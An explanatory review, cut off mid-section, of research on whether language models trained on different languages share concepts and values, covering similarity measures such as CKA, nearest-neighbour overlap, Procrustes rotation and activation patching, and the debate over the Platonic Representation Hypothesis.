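# Do AI models trained on different languages converge on the same concepts and values?

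## What would count as two models sharing a concept or a value?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a great deal of writing, mostly English for the best-known models, and then adapt it to answer questions and follow instructions. Some models learn from a single language, but most commercial ones learn from many, and people use them in all of those languages. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a model trained on Chinese or Arabic forms the same concepts as one trained on English, and whether the two express the same values.

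This question matters in practice because companies now write down the values their models should follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both rely on words like "privacy" and "respect". Such a document works in Swahili only if the model's concept of privacy in Swahili is close enough to what the document's writers had in mind.

Two comparisons are relevant here, and they are easy to confuse. One is between separate monolingual models, such as a model trained only on English text and a model trained only on German. The other is within a single multilingual model, prompted in English and then in German.

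A finding about a multilingual model may not hold for separately trained monolingual models. A multilingual model processes English and German with the same parameters, often shares pieces of vocabulary between them, and is trained on both together. If the two languages share a concept in that model, joint training may be the whole explanation. Two monolingual models have none of this in common, so any agreement between them must have another source, presumably the structure of language or the world it describes. Conversely, matching concepts in separately trained English and German models wouldn't show that a multilingual model treats its languages alike. It could still process them along partly separate routes, and the later training that shapes its behaviour may work better in some languages than in others.

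In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) suspect that joint training produces some of the sharing in multilingual models and that the rest would arise without it. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), an early attempt to put the two comparisons on one scale, found languages only slightly more alike inside bilingual models than across monolingual ones. This hints that joint training contributes less than one might think, although similar scores can have different causes.

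### How text becomes numbers

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, and what it adds depends on that token and the tokens before it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the step as

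$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector of the *i*-th token after layer *j*, and $f_j$ is the computation that the layer performs. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the token at that point. The word "bank" starts out with one vector, and some layers later it has a different one in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans.

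To get a single vector for a whole sentence, researchers have to pool the token vectors, for instance by averaging them or giving later tokens more weight. Such choices affect how similar two models appear. When Zhou and colleagues compared the same models word by word instead of sentence by sentence, the similarity scores roughly halved.

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token of raw text. Nobody tells the model what a cat or a promise is. It forms whatever concepts it has because they help with prediction. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Dumas and colleagues point out that instruction and safety training in English alone carries over to other languages, as one would expect if the languages already shared representations. A model that has only been pretrained may well have a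 concept of poison, but it has no policy of declining to discuss it. Researchers can therefore look for evidence about concepts in pretrained models, but they need post-trained models for evidence about refusals.

### Testing for a shared concept

Suppose an English model has a vector for "cat" and a French model has one for "chat". Comparing the two vectors number by number is useless, because the order and orientation of the dimensions in each model are arbitrary results of training. Even two models trained in the same way would not match if they started from different random weights. Researchers have developed progressively stricter tests that avoid this problem.

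The weakest requirement is that the two models agree on which inputs are similar to each other. To test this, researchers can give English sentences to one model and their French translations to the other, then make a table for each model of how similar its vectors are for every pair of sentences. The rows and columns of the two tables match, so researchers can compare the tables even though they cannot compare the vectors directly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) define alignment this way in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, and conjecture that networks trained on different data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

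Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, condenses the comparison into a score from 0 to 1. Let *X* hold the first model's vectors, one row per sentence, and *Y* the second model's, with every column shifted so that it averages zero. The linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

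where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric reading. Treat each centred similarity table as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two.

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either set of vectors doesn't change the score. Stretching some dimensions more than others does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same score to all representations with as many independent dimensions as there are test inputs, so such an index can't be used to compare wide networks on modest test sets.

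A few directions with large variance can dominate CKA, so two models may score high even if they differ in all the finer details. Unrelated representations also score above zero in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that their score rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wide models look similar by chance. A sensible precaution is to pair each sentence with the translation of a different sentence and see how far the score falls.

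The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at close range. For each input *i*, one lists its *k* closest neighbours in the first model, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$, and averages the overlap over all *n* inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

In an example with six sentences and *k* = 2, one sentence's closest neighbours among the other five (a, b, c, d and e) might be {a, b} in the English model and {b, c} in the French model. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the sentence scores 0.5. If all six sentences score 0.5, the pair of models also scores 0.5.

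That score is barely better than chance. If the French model's two neighbours had been picked at random from the five available inputs, a and b would each have had a 2/5 chance of being picked, so the expected score would be 0.4. A random pick would include at least one of them 70% of the time. In general, the expected score by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1). With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, the setting that Huh and colleagues used, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so a score of 0.1 would be about ten times the chance level.

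The score therefore means little without both *k* and the collection size *n*, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Back into Plato's Cave*. If *k* rises to *n* − 1, each neighbour list contains every other item, so all models agree perfectly. If *k* stays at 10 while the collection grows to a million, the ten nearest neighbours are all very similar to the query, and models must make much finer distinctions to agree on them. The score also leaves out the actual distances and everything outside the nearest *k*.

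A stronger requirement is that a simple map should carry one model's vectors onto the other's. Similar tables suggest that such a map exists without identifying it. The Procrustes rotation is the matrix *W* that solves

$$W^{\star} = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ restricts *W* to rotations and reflections. The exact solution is $W^{\star} = UV^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ (a standard way of splitting a matrix into two rotations and a stretch). Researchers fit *W* on some of the parallel sentences and test it on the rest. They apply *W* to the vector of an unseen English sentence and check whether the closest French vector belongs to its translation.

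A flexible enough map can fit almost any cloud of points onto any other, so a good fit would be weak evidence that the two were alike. A rotation cannot bend or stretch a cloud, so if it fits well, the two clouds already had nearly the same shape. The method ignores each space's original orientation by design. It also has two limitations. Because it minimises total error, it can fit well overall while misplacing a few distinctions, possibly the interesting ones, and it needs some known translations to start from. Inside one multilingual model, the rotation is unnecessary because both languages already use the same coordinates, and researchers can check directly whether "cat" and the French "chat" receive similar vectors.

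All of this depends on what counts as the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should state which transformations they regard as changing only the description of a representation. If only rotations qualify, angles and distances are facts about the representation. If any invertible linear map qualifies, angles and distances no longer count, and only weaker facts remain, such as which points lie on a common line or plane. Two teams that report a "shared representation" may therefore be making claims of quite different strength.

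The most demanding test moves an internal state from one run into another and watches the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with landmarks. Run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors. Run it again on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the vector at a chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the output now leans towards "Paris" and away from "Rome", the transplanted vector carried information about the landmark. For a source prompt *S* and a target prompt *T*, the operation is

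$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead show where the model represents the language. Dumas and colleagues use this kind of patching within single multilingual models. Zhou and colleagues use it between separate monolingual models, so they apply the Procrustes rotation to the English vector before inserting it into the German model. They then measure whether the German model's output moves towards the answer to the English prompt.

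Patching is better evidence than geometry alone, because a similarity between two spaces may have no effect on what either model does, whereas a transplanted state that changes the answer is one that the receiving model can use. Patching results are limited mostly in scope. They hold for the prompts in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, and what they show depends on the design. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the patched state was sufficient for it, while a patch that destroys a behaviour shows that the original state was necessary, and neither result implies the other.

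Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that patching one place at a time cannot generally show whether the effect would persist if another part of the model also changed. When they tested this directly, the effect did persist, shifting by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, but this result covers only one well-studied mechanism in the small model GPT-2.

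*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that a state transferred from another network can work in the receiving network even if it looks nothing like the states that network normally produces. The risk of mistaking working transfer for similarity seems greatest when researchers tune the connecting map for success on the task itself. Zhou and colleagues fitted their rotation to match parallel sentences and then applied it unchanged to factual questions, so this objection applies less to their experiment.

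### Where a concept stops

Two models could pass all of these tests and still differ on the concept boundary, the line between the cases a concept covers and those it does not. The usual experiments are poorly suited to detecting such differences. When Dumas and colleagues score a translation of the concept SHOP into French, they accept "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". All three are good translations, but accepting any of them means the score cannot show which establishments a model would put under which word. Parallel sentences have the same weakness. A translator has already decided that the two versions match, so the material consists largely of cases on which the languages agree, while human languages tend to differ on borderline cases.

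To see how a boundary can move while everything else stays put, it helps to have the notion of a direction, a line in representation space along which some property increases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as its example: the further an input's vector reaches along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as involving fur. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, obtain a direction for harmfulness by averaging the vectors of harmful prompts ($\mu_H$), averaging those of harmless prompts ($\mu_N$), and subtracting:

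$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

The number *s*(*x*) is the harmfulness score of prompt *x*. They use *v* both to compute this score and to change the model's behavior, by adding *v* to the model's vectors or removing it. Yao and colleagues caution that a direction for measuring a property and a direction for changing behavior are different mathematical objects, even when the same list of numbers represents both, so success at one use is not automatically evidence for the other.

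*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) spells out that a direction encodes which attribute is at issue, not how much of it is present. The threshold for a high enough score has to come from something else. If six requests have harmfulness scores of 1 through 6 in English, a model that refuses anything above 3.5 refuses three of them. If each request scores two points lower in Khmer and the threshold stays the same, the model refuses only one. Its decision changes for two of the six requests, even though CKA between the two sets of scores is 1 (because centring removes the shift), the neighbour lists are identical, and the best rotation leaves no error on centred data.

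In three multilingual models, Aziz and colleagues found that a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, though the harmful prompts scored lower there. One or two examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold between them.

This result measures how well a model's internal score separates examples labelled "harmful" in the benchmark from those labelled "harmless". It doesn't show that English and Khmer ideas of harm differ. Finding out whether Khmer speakers would put the boundary between harmful and harmless elsewhere, and whether a model trained on Khmer text would agree with them, would take borderline cases and native speakers to judge them.

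### What "values" can mean

"Value" is a looser word than "concept", and studies of language models use it for at least four different things. To study privacy, for example, a researcher can ask a model to rate its importance from one to ten, which gives a survey answer. She can ask whether an employer did wrong by reading his staff's messages to catch a thief, which gives a judgement on a case. She can ask for help with secretly tracking a partner's phone and see whether the model refuses. Or she can look inside the model for a direction that separates intrusions on privacy from innocent requests. Only the survey answer, the judgement and the refusal are expressed values, meaning that they appear in what the model writes, regardless of what produced them.

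A model's survey answers can differ from its judgements, much as a person's can. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. Several of the studies reviewed in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found a considerable gap between the two.

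Some of that gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract pairwise questions and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas, then correlated the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). For a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer that way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them, because too few firm choices remained to base a ranking on.

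Hedging can complicate comparisons between languages. If a model hedges more often in Thai than in English, its values may look different in the two languages even though its firm preferences are the same.

Refusing a request is also distinct from representing it as harmful. In the multilingual model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines, the internal change that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.1. The model detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in late ones. Detection apparently still contributes to refusal, at least in the models that Aziz and colleagues studied, where removing the harmfulness direction in the middle layers cut refusals of harmful prompts to below 15%. But a model can detect that a request is harmful in some language and still comply, so a count of refusals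 is poor evidence about whether the concept of harm is present.

Two models can share a value concept but give it different weights. Suppose two models both rate a plan to scan private messages for threats at −5 for privacy and +4 for safety. One weights the two values equally, gets a total of −1 and rejects the plan. The other multiplies the safety score by 1.5, gets +1 and accepts it. These models have the same concepts but different priorities. A third model also weights the values equally, but it treats a scan as barely affecting privacy unless a person reads the messages. It therefore rates the plan at −1 for privacy and +4 for safety, gets +3 and accepts it. Its verdict matches the second model's, but it results from a narrower concept of privacy.

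More verdicts on this one plan could not tell those explanations apart. A researcher has to ask the models two separate questions, whether the scan intrudes on privacy and whether safety outweighs the intrusion. If the models disagree on the first question, they have different concepts of privacy, and if they agree on it but still reach opposite verdicts, they weigh privacy against safety differently. Researchers can observe these weights only where values conflict, because a model can endorse privacy without limit if it never has to give up privacy for anything else.

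Survey questions are especially bad at separating how a respondent understands a concept from how much weight they give it. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project to align models with Sri Lankan societal values, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question used that phrase, but endorsed the idea more strongly when a scenario described it. The researchers attributed this to an unfamiliar term rather than rejection of the value. A language model prompted in Sinhala could produce the same pattern. Its low rating might reflect a low priority, a phrase that is rare in Sinhala text, or a nearest Sinhala equivalent that covers a somewhat different set of freedoms.

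## Do models of different kinds and from different makers learn the same representations?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Huh and colleagues, makes the broadest claim about shared concepts. It argues that neural networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different objectives and from different kinds of input, such as pictures and text. Such networks differ far more than an English model and a Chinese one do. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and models recover the world that cast them. If this were right, the training language would hardly matter, because English and Arabic text would describe the same objects.

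In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models trained only on text. They then computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10, treating each image and its caption as the same input. Because they didn't know in advance which layers to compare, they tried every pair and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks resembled each other more. The image–text scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remainder was noise or a real difference.

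"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, a representation that serves many tasks has to meet many constraints at once, and few representations can. Second, larger models can search a wider range of possibilities, so two of them are more likely to find the same optimum, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which makes a large model less likely to end up with a needlessly complicated one that also fits its data.

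They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose the world is a series of discrete events, and each photograph or sentence identifies exactly one of them. Train a model to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the inner product of its vectors becomes

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

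where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and *c* is a constant. Two events that coincide four times as often as chance predicts get log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Relabelling the events as pictures or as sentences leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same table of similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, and some sentences can't be pictured, such as Huh and colleagues' example, "I believe in the freedom of speech". Most value words can't be pictured either, which makes the hypothesis harder to extend to values. The proof also covers only contrastive training, in which a model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next token.

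### How much agreement arises by chance

Part of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. Gröger and colleagues trace it to the width (the number of entries in each vector) and depth (the number of layers) of large models.

Width inflates CKA. The top half of the CKA formula adds up the squared covariances between every dimension of one model and every dimension of the other. In a finite sample these covariances are never exactly zero, even for unrelated data, and because they are squared they cannot cancel out. For two independent sets of standardised vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions, measured on *n* inputs, Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected total is

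$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where *C* is the table of covariances. After normalisation, the chance level of CKA for pure noise in two models of equal width *d* works out at roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for vectors of 256 entries and 0.8 for vectors of 4,096. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller for them, but it still favours wide models. The neighbour score largely escapes the problem, because its chance level does not depend on width.

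Depth inflates any similarity score if researchers report only the highest-scoring pair of layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 possible pairs. The highest of 768 noisy scores is well above their average, and it tends to rise as the number of pairs grows. Capable models tend to be both wider and deeper, so width and depth both inflate their scores.

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions and compute the score again. If the original analysis searched all the layer pairs for a maximum, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and repeat the whole search, so that the baseline benefits from the same luck. After a couple of hundred shuffles, they take as a threshold *τ* the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, and rescale the real score *s*:

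$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a raw score of 0.50 becomes zero.

They then repeated the image–text comparison on 204 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues no longer saw a systematic increase in CKA with scale. For a distance based on the Procrustes rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models placed the same items close together but at different distances from each other. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

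Their contrast between local and global structure may be too simple. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. CKA compares the sizes of similarities across the whole collection, while the neighbour score records only which items are neighbours. Models might therefore agree locally but not globally, or they might, at every scale, agree on rankings but not on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses as different criteria within one ordered family, which would explain how both sides can reach different conclusions from sound results.

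### Coarse categories and fine detail

An item's nearest neighbors depend on what else is in the collection. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may be the other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same make. Both sets of neighbors are reasonable, but they hardly overlap.

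Koepke and colleagues measured this effect with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA. When they went from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* fixed at 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, so the two models' representations have something in common, but fewer than one in a hundred of their neighbours match.

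Koepke and colleagues checked whether the larger collections had simply made the test too hard. They compared pairs of models that process the same kind of input, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP (a model trained on images together with their captions). These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the test can evidently detect fine-grained agreement where it exists.

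The image–text score did stay stable when *k* grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement Gröger found after calibration was also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% too. In their view, the neighbour overlap that remained after calibration and the global similarity that disappeared both reflect the same rough overlap between categories. This is a convincing criticism of the word "local", but it doesn't undermine the calibration method.

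They also compared the fine detail of the representations directly, using ImageNet photographs with descriptions of up to 500 words. For each model they listed the distances between all pairs of items, then measured how well two models' lists agreed in rank order. Vision models from different families reached a correlation of about 0.82. Pairs of one vision model and one language model reached only 51–58% of the agreement found between vision models, compared with 83–92% on CKA, which a few broad directions dominate. This is compatible with Gröger's main finding, that calibrated CKA stops rising with model size. Longer descriptions improved agreement up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words and then made little difference. If missing information were the only obstacle, fuller descriptions should have kept closing the gap, so the two kinds of model seem to organise the same information differently.

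Researchers disagree about whether more capable language models still align more closely with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with alignment, presumably because arithmetic has little to do with what pictures show. With the better captions, alignment scores between language and vision models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between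 models of the same kind. But all these measurements compared ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so they support the trend only at the coarse level that Koepke and colleagues already accept.

Size may also matter less than the training text. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a score of 0.184 for a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the text that accompanies 940 million web images. Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. The small model also had a different training objective, which may explain part of the difference.

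### Language models from different makers

Comparisons between models that take the same kind of input give much stronger results, and they are more relevant here because models trained on different languages are all trained on text. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal state at a given layer that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then compared the arrangement of 1,456 of these directions across models.

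The study measured agreement between model families using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. Agreement rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when the word labels were shuffled. Similarity in global structure between language models therefore remained under the kind of correction that weakened the image–text trend. Agreement increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, which gives little support to the idea that models keep converging as they get larger.

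Directions taken from one model could also steer another. Murphy and Brostow fitted a Procrustes rotation on 6,000 words, used it to map the directions for other words from one model into another, and added them to the second model's internal state. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map, so the two models must arrange most of these directions in nearly the same way relative to one another.

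Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a translator, vec2vec, between two models' text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare passages, without information about which vectors came from the same text. The training data contains up to a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages. Small networks map both sets into a shared space and out again. They are trained to produce translated vectors that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

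To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues used it to translate the vector of an unseen passage, then looked for the closest match among 8,192 real vectors in the target model. Across five text-embedding models, the closest match was the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time. Vec2vec is a flexible map, but it was trained without known pairs, so it could succeed only if the two sets of vectors already had matching shapes in considerable detail. Koepke and colleagues looked for this kind of fine-grained agreement between images and text and did not find it.

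The method has limits. When translating to or from CLIP, which learned partly from images, it picked the right passage between 0% and 72% of the time. On hospital records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia-based training text, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. They restrict their claim to models with the same objective and kind of input.

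Most developers also train their models on much the same web text, mainly English, and vec2vec's test passages were in English too. The agreement between Llama and Qwen could therefore come from the world the text describes, from the English language, or from training on many of the same pages. Only comparisons between models trained on separate languages can begin to distinguish these causes.

### Why untrained models look even more alike

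Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the representations of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained models, whose weights were still random. The untrained models were more alike, with a mean CKA (a measure of similarity between representations) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that a shared architecture makes models similar from the start and that learning then makes them less similar. On their account, the similarity that remains after training comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics rather than from convergence on reality.

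Width alone cannot explain the result, because neighbour overlap, which width barely affects, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang counted five neighbours among 800 problems, so chance would give an overlap of about 0.006. The untrained networks' overlap is far above that, which shows that they do arrange these problems alike.

Random networks may agree with each other because they pick up surface resemblances between prompts. A random network still mixes the random vectors of the tokens it receives, so two prompts that share many tokens, or have the same layout, will probably have similar representations in any such network. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, so problems from the same benchmark resembled each other on the surface. Training could then replace this resemblance with similarities of meaning,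 on which models agree less closely.

If so, a high raw score is not enough to show that models have learned to converge. The similarity between trained models could still be learned, because a score measures how much two models agree, not what they agree about. Inputs with no surface resemblance provide better evidence. An untrained model assigns random vectors to words, so architecture alone could not have produced Murphy and Brostow's agreement across families. Untrained networks also have almost no basis for agreement when one receives photographs and the other captions. Parallel sentences in English and Chinese have little surface resemblance apart from numerals, punctuation and sentence length.

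Training also brought models closer together in one setting. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how a simulated environment would change after an action. Each network received its input from a different vision model, which was kept fixed. Between the first and tenth passes through the data, the networks that used transformers (the design behind current language models) as their vision models often became more similar to a reference network. The one that used a convolutional network, an older design for images, remained very different from the reference. Architecture can apparently hinder convergence, as well as make models look as if they have converged.

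Usama and Chang's other results suggest that models can represent a question similarly and still answer it differently. The trained models had a mean CKA of 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state begins to predict whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the later layers. Pairs of models that gave different answers were, if anything, slightly more alike than pairs that gave the same answer. Murphy and Brostow's high scores in late layers don't contradict this, because they measured something else. Two models can have matching directions for "yes" and "no", yet on the same question one can move toward "yes" and the other toward "no". Likewise, models that represent a moral dilemma in the same way would not necessarily reach the same verdict.

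### Shared attributes with different weights

Why would models agree about neighbours and disagree about distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models share a record of which attributes each thing has, and differ in how strongly they encode them. They write a model's representation of an input *x* as

$$f(x) = A\,\big(z(x) \odot m(x)\big) + \eta$$

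Here *z*(*x*) is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes *x* has, and it is the same for every model. The list *m*(*x*) holds each attribute's strength in a particular model, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The matrix *A* contains that model's direction for each attribute, and *η* is noise.

Suppose a fox shares two attributes with a cat, "animal" and "furry", a trout shares only "animal", and a lorry shares neither. If the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity between two things is roughly the sum of the contributions from the attributes they share. In one model "animal" contributes 0.5 and "furry" 0.2, so the fox, trout and lorry have similarities to the cat of 0.7, 0.5 and 0. In another model these contributions are swapped, and the similarities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The order is the same in both models, but the trout is much more similar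 to the cat in the first.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea by applying sparse autoencoders to 30 sets of representations from text, image and combined models. These networks re-express a dense vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. In most pairs of sets, the features matched better than the original vectors, especially between images and text. This supports the view that the attributes are what the models share. The evidence is limited to models of up to four billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as features that merge several meanings.

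Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger's account of width. They argue that a wider model has more room to keep its attribute directions apart, so its similarity to other models may really be higher. That may be true, but a real gain should remain after the shuffling correction, and most of the trend in CKA disappeared.

They also found that pairs of text models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The shortfall was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if models estimate each word's meaning from a sample of its uses. If the same is true in other languages, a word that is rare in the training text could have a badly aligned vector even if it means exactly the same thing as its English equivalent.

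The equation also assumes that *z* is common to all models. This is plausible for foxes and lorries. But for values, we can't assume that models trained on different languages would apply an attribute such as "disrespectful" to the same cases, because that is the question we are trying to answer.

### What a representation is about

Even perfect alignment may not show that two models represent the same things. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar geometry does not determine what a representation is about. They draw on a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs regularly trigger a certain internal state, and a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. The state could mean "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could mean "dog or horse in poor light" and always be right. A record of what triggers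 the state fits both interpretations.

Fodor's problem also applies to alignment scores, because they compare models only with each other, not with the world. Two models that both mistake horses in dim light for dogs would align perfectly. Landau and Keren treat the chance similarity that Gröger found as a practical symptom of this problem, but that seems mistaken, because shuffling corrects for chance similarity, while Fodor's problem would remain even if the calibrated score were exactly 1.

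The best reply, which Landau and Keren themselves develop, is that what a state represents depends on what it does. On the theory associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating to the rest of the system. If an animal has a state because it helped the animal's ancestors deal with dogs, then the state is in error when a horse triggers it. Language models have no such ancestors, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning and feedback can also establish functions, and training might count as one or the other. Researchers would then have to find out how later parts of a network use a state, which they can't learn from measures of similarity.

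Murphy and Brostow's experiments provide some evidence that models with matching geometry also use it in the same way. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a Llama model that had only processed text, and mapped it into a Qwen model that also accepts images, using a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the result to the Qwen model's internal representation of a photograph of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. Similar transfers worked in both directions between language models and image classifiers trained without any text.

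That is still only a partial answer. The photograph test covered 12 everyday kinds of object, and it cannot show whether the direction stands for elephants or for anything large and grey with a trunk. Researchers would need to test cases where the two differ, such as a mammoth or a statue, so Fodor's problem returns as a question about where the concept's boundary lies. For elephants, they can at least collect the photographs and ask people what is in them. This is harder for privacy, because people may disagree about the borderline cases, and which cases they disagree about may vary by language.

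## Do models trained on a single language arrive at the same concepts?

Work on this question began with word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older language software assigned to each word. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained one set of vectors on English text and another on Spanish. Each vector had to help predict the words around its own word, so "school" and "university" ended up close together because they appear in similar contexts. Mikolov and colleagues then took 5,000 frequent English words with their Spanish translations and looked for the matrix *W* that minimises

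$$\sum_{i} \lVert W x_i - z_i \rVert^2$$

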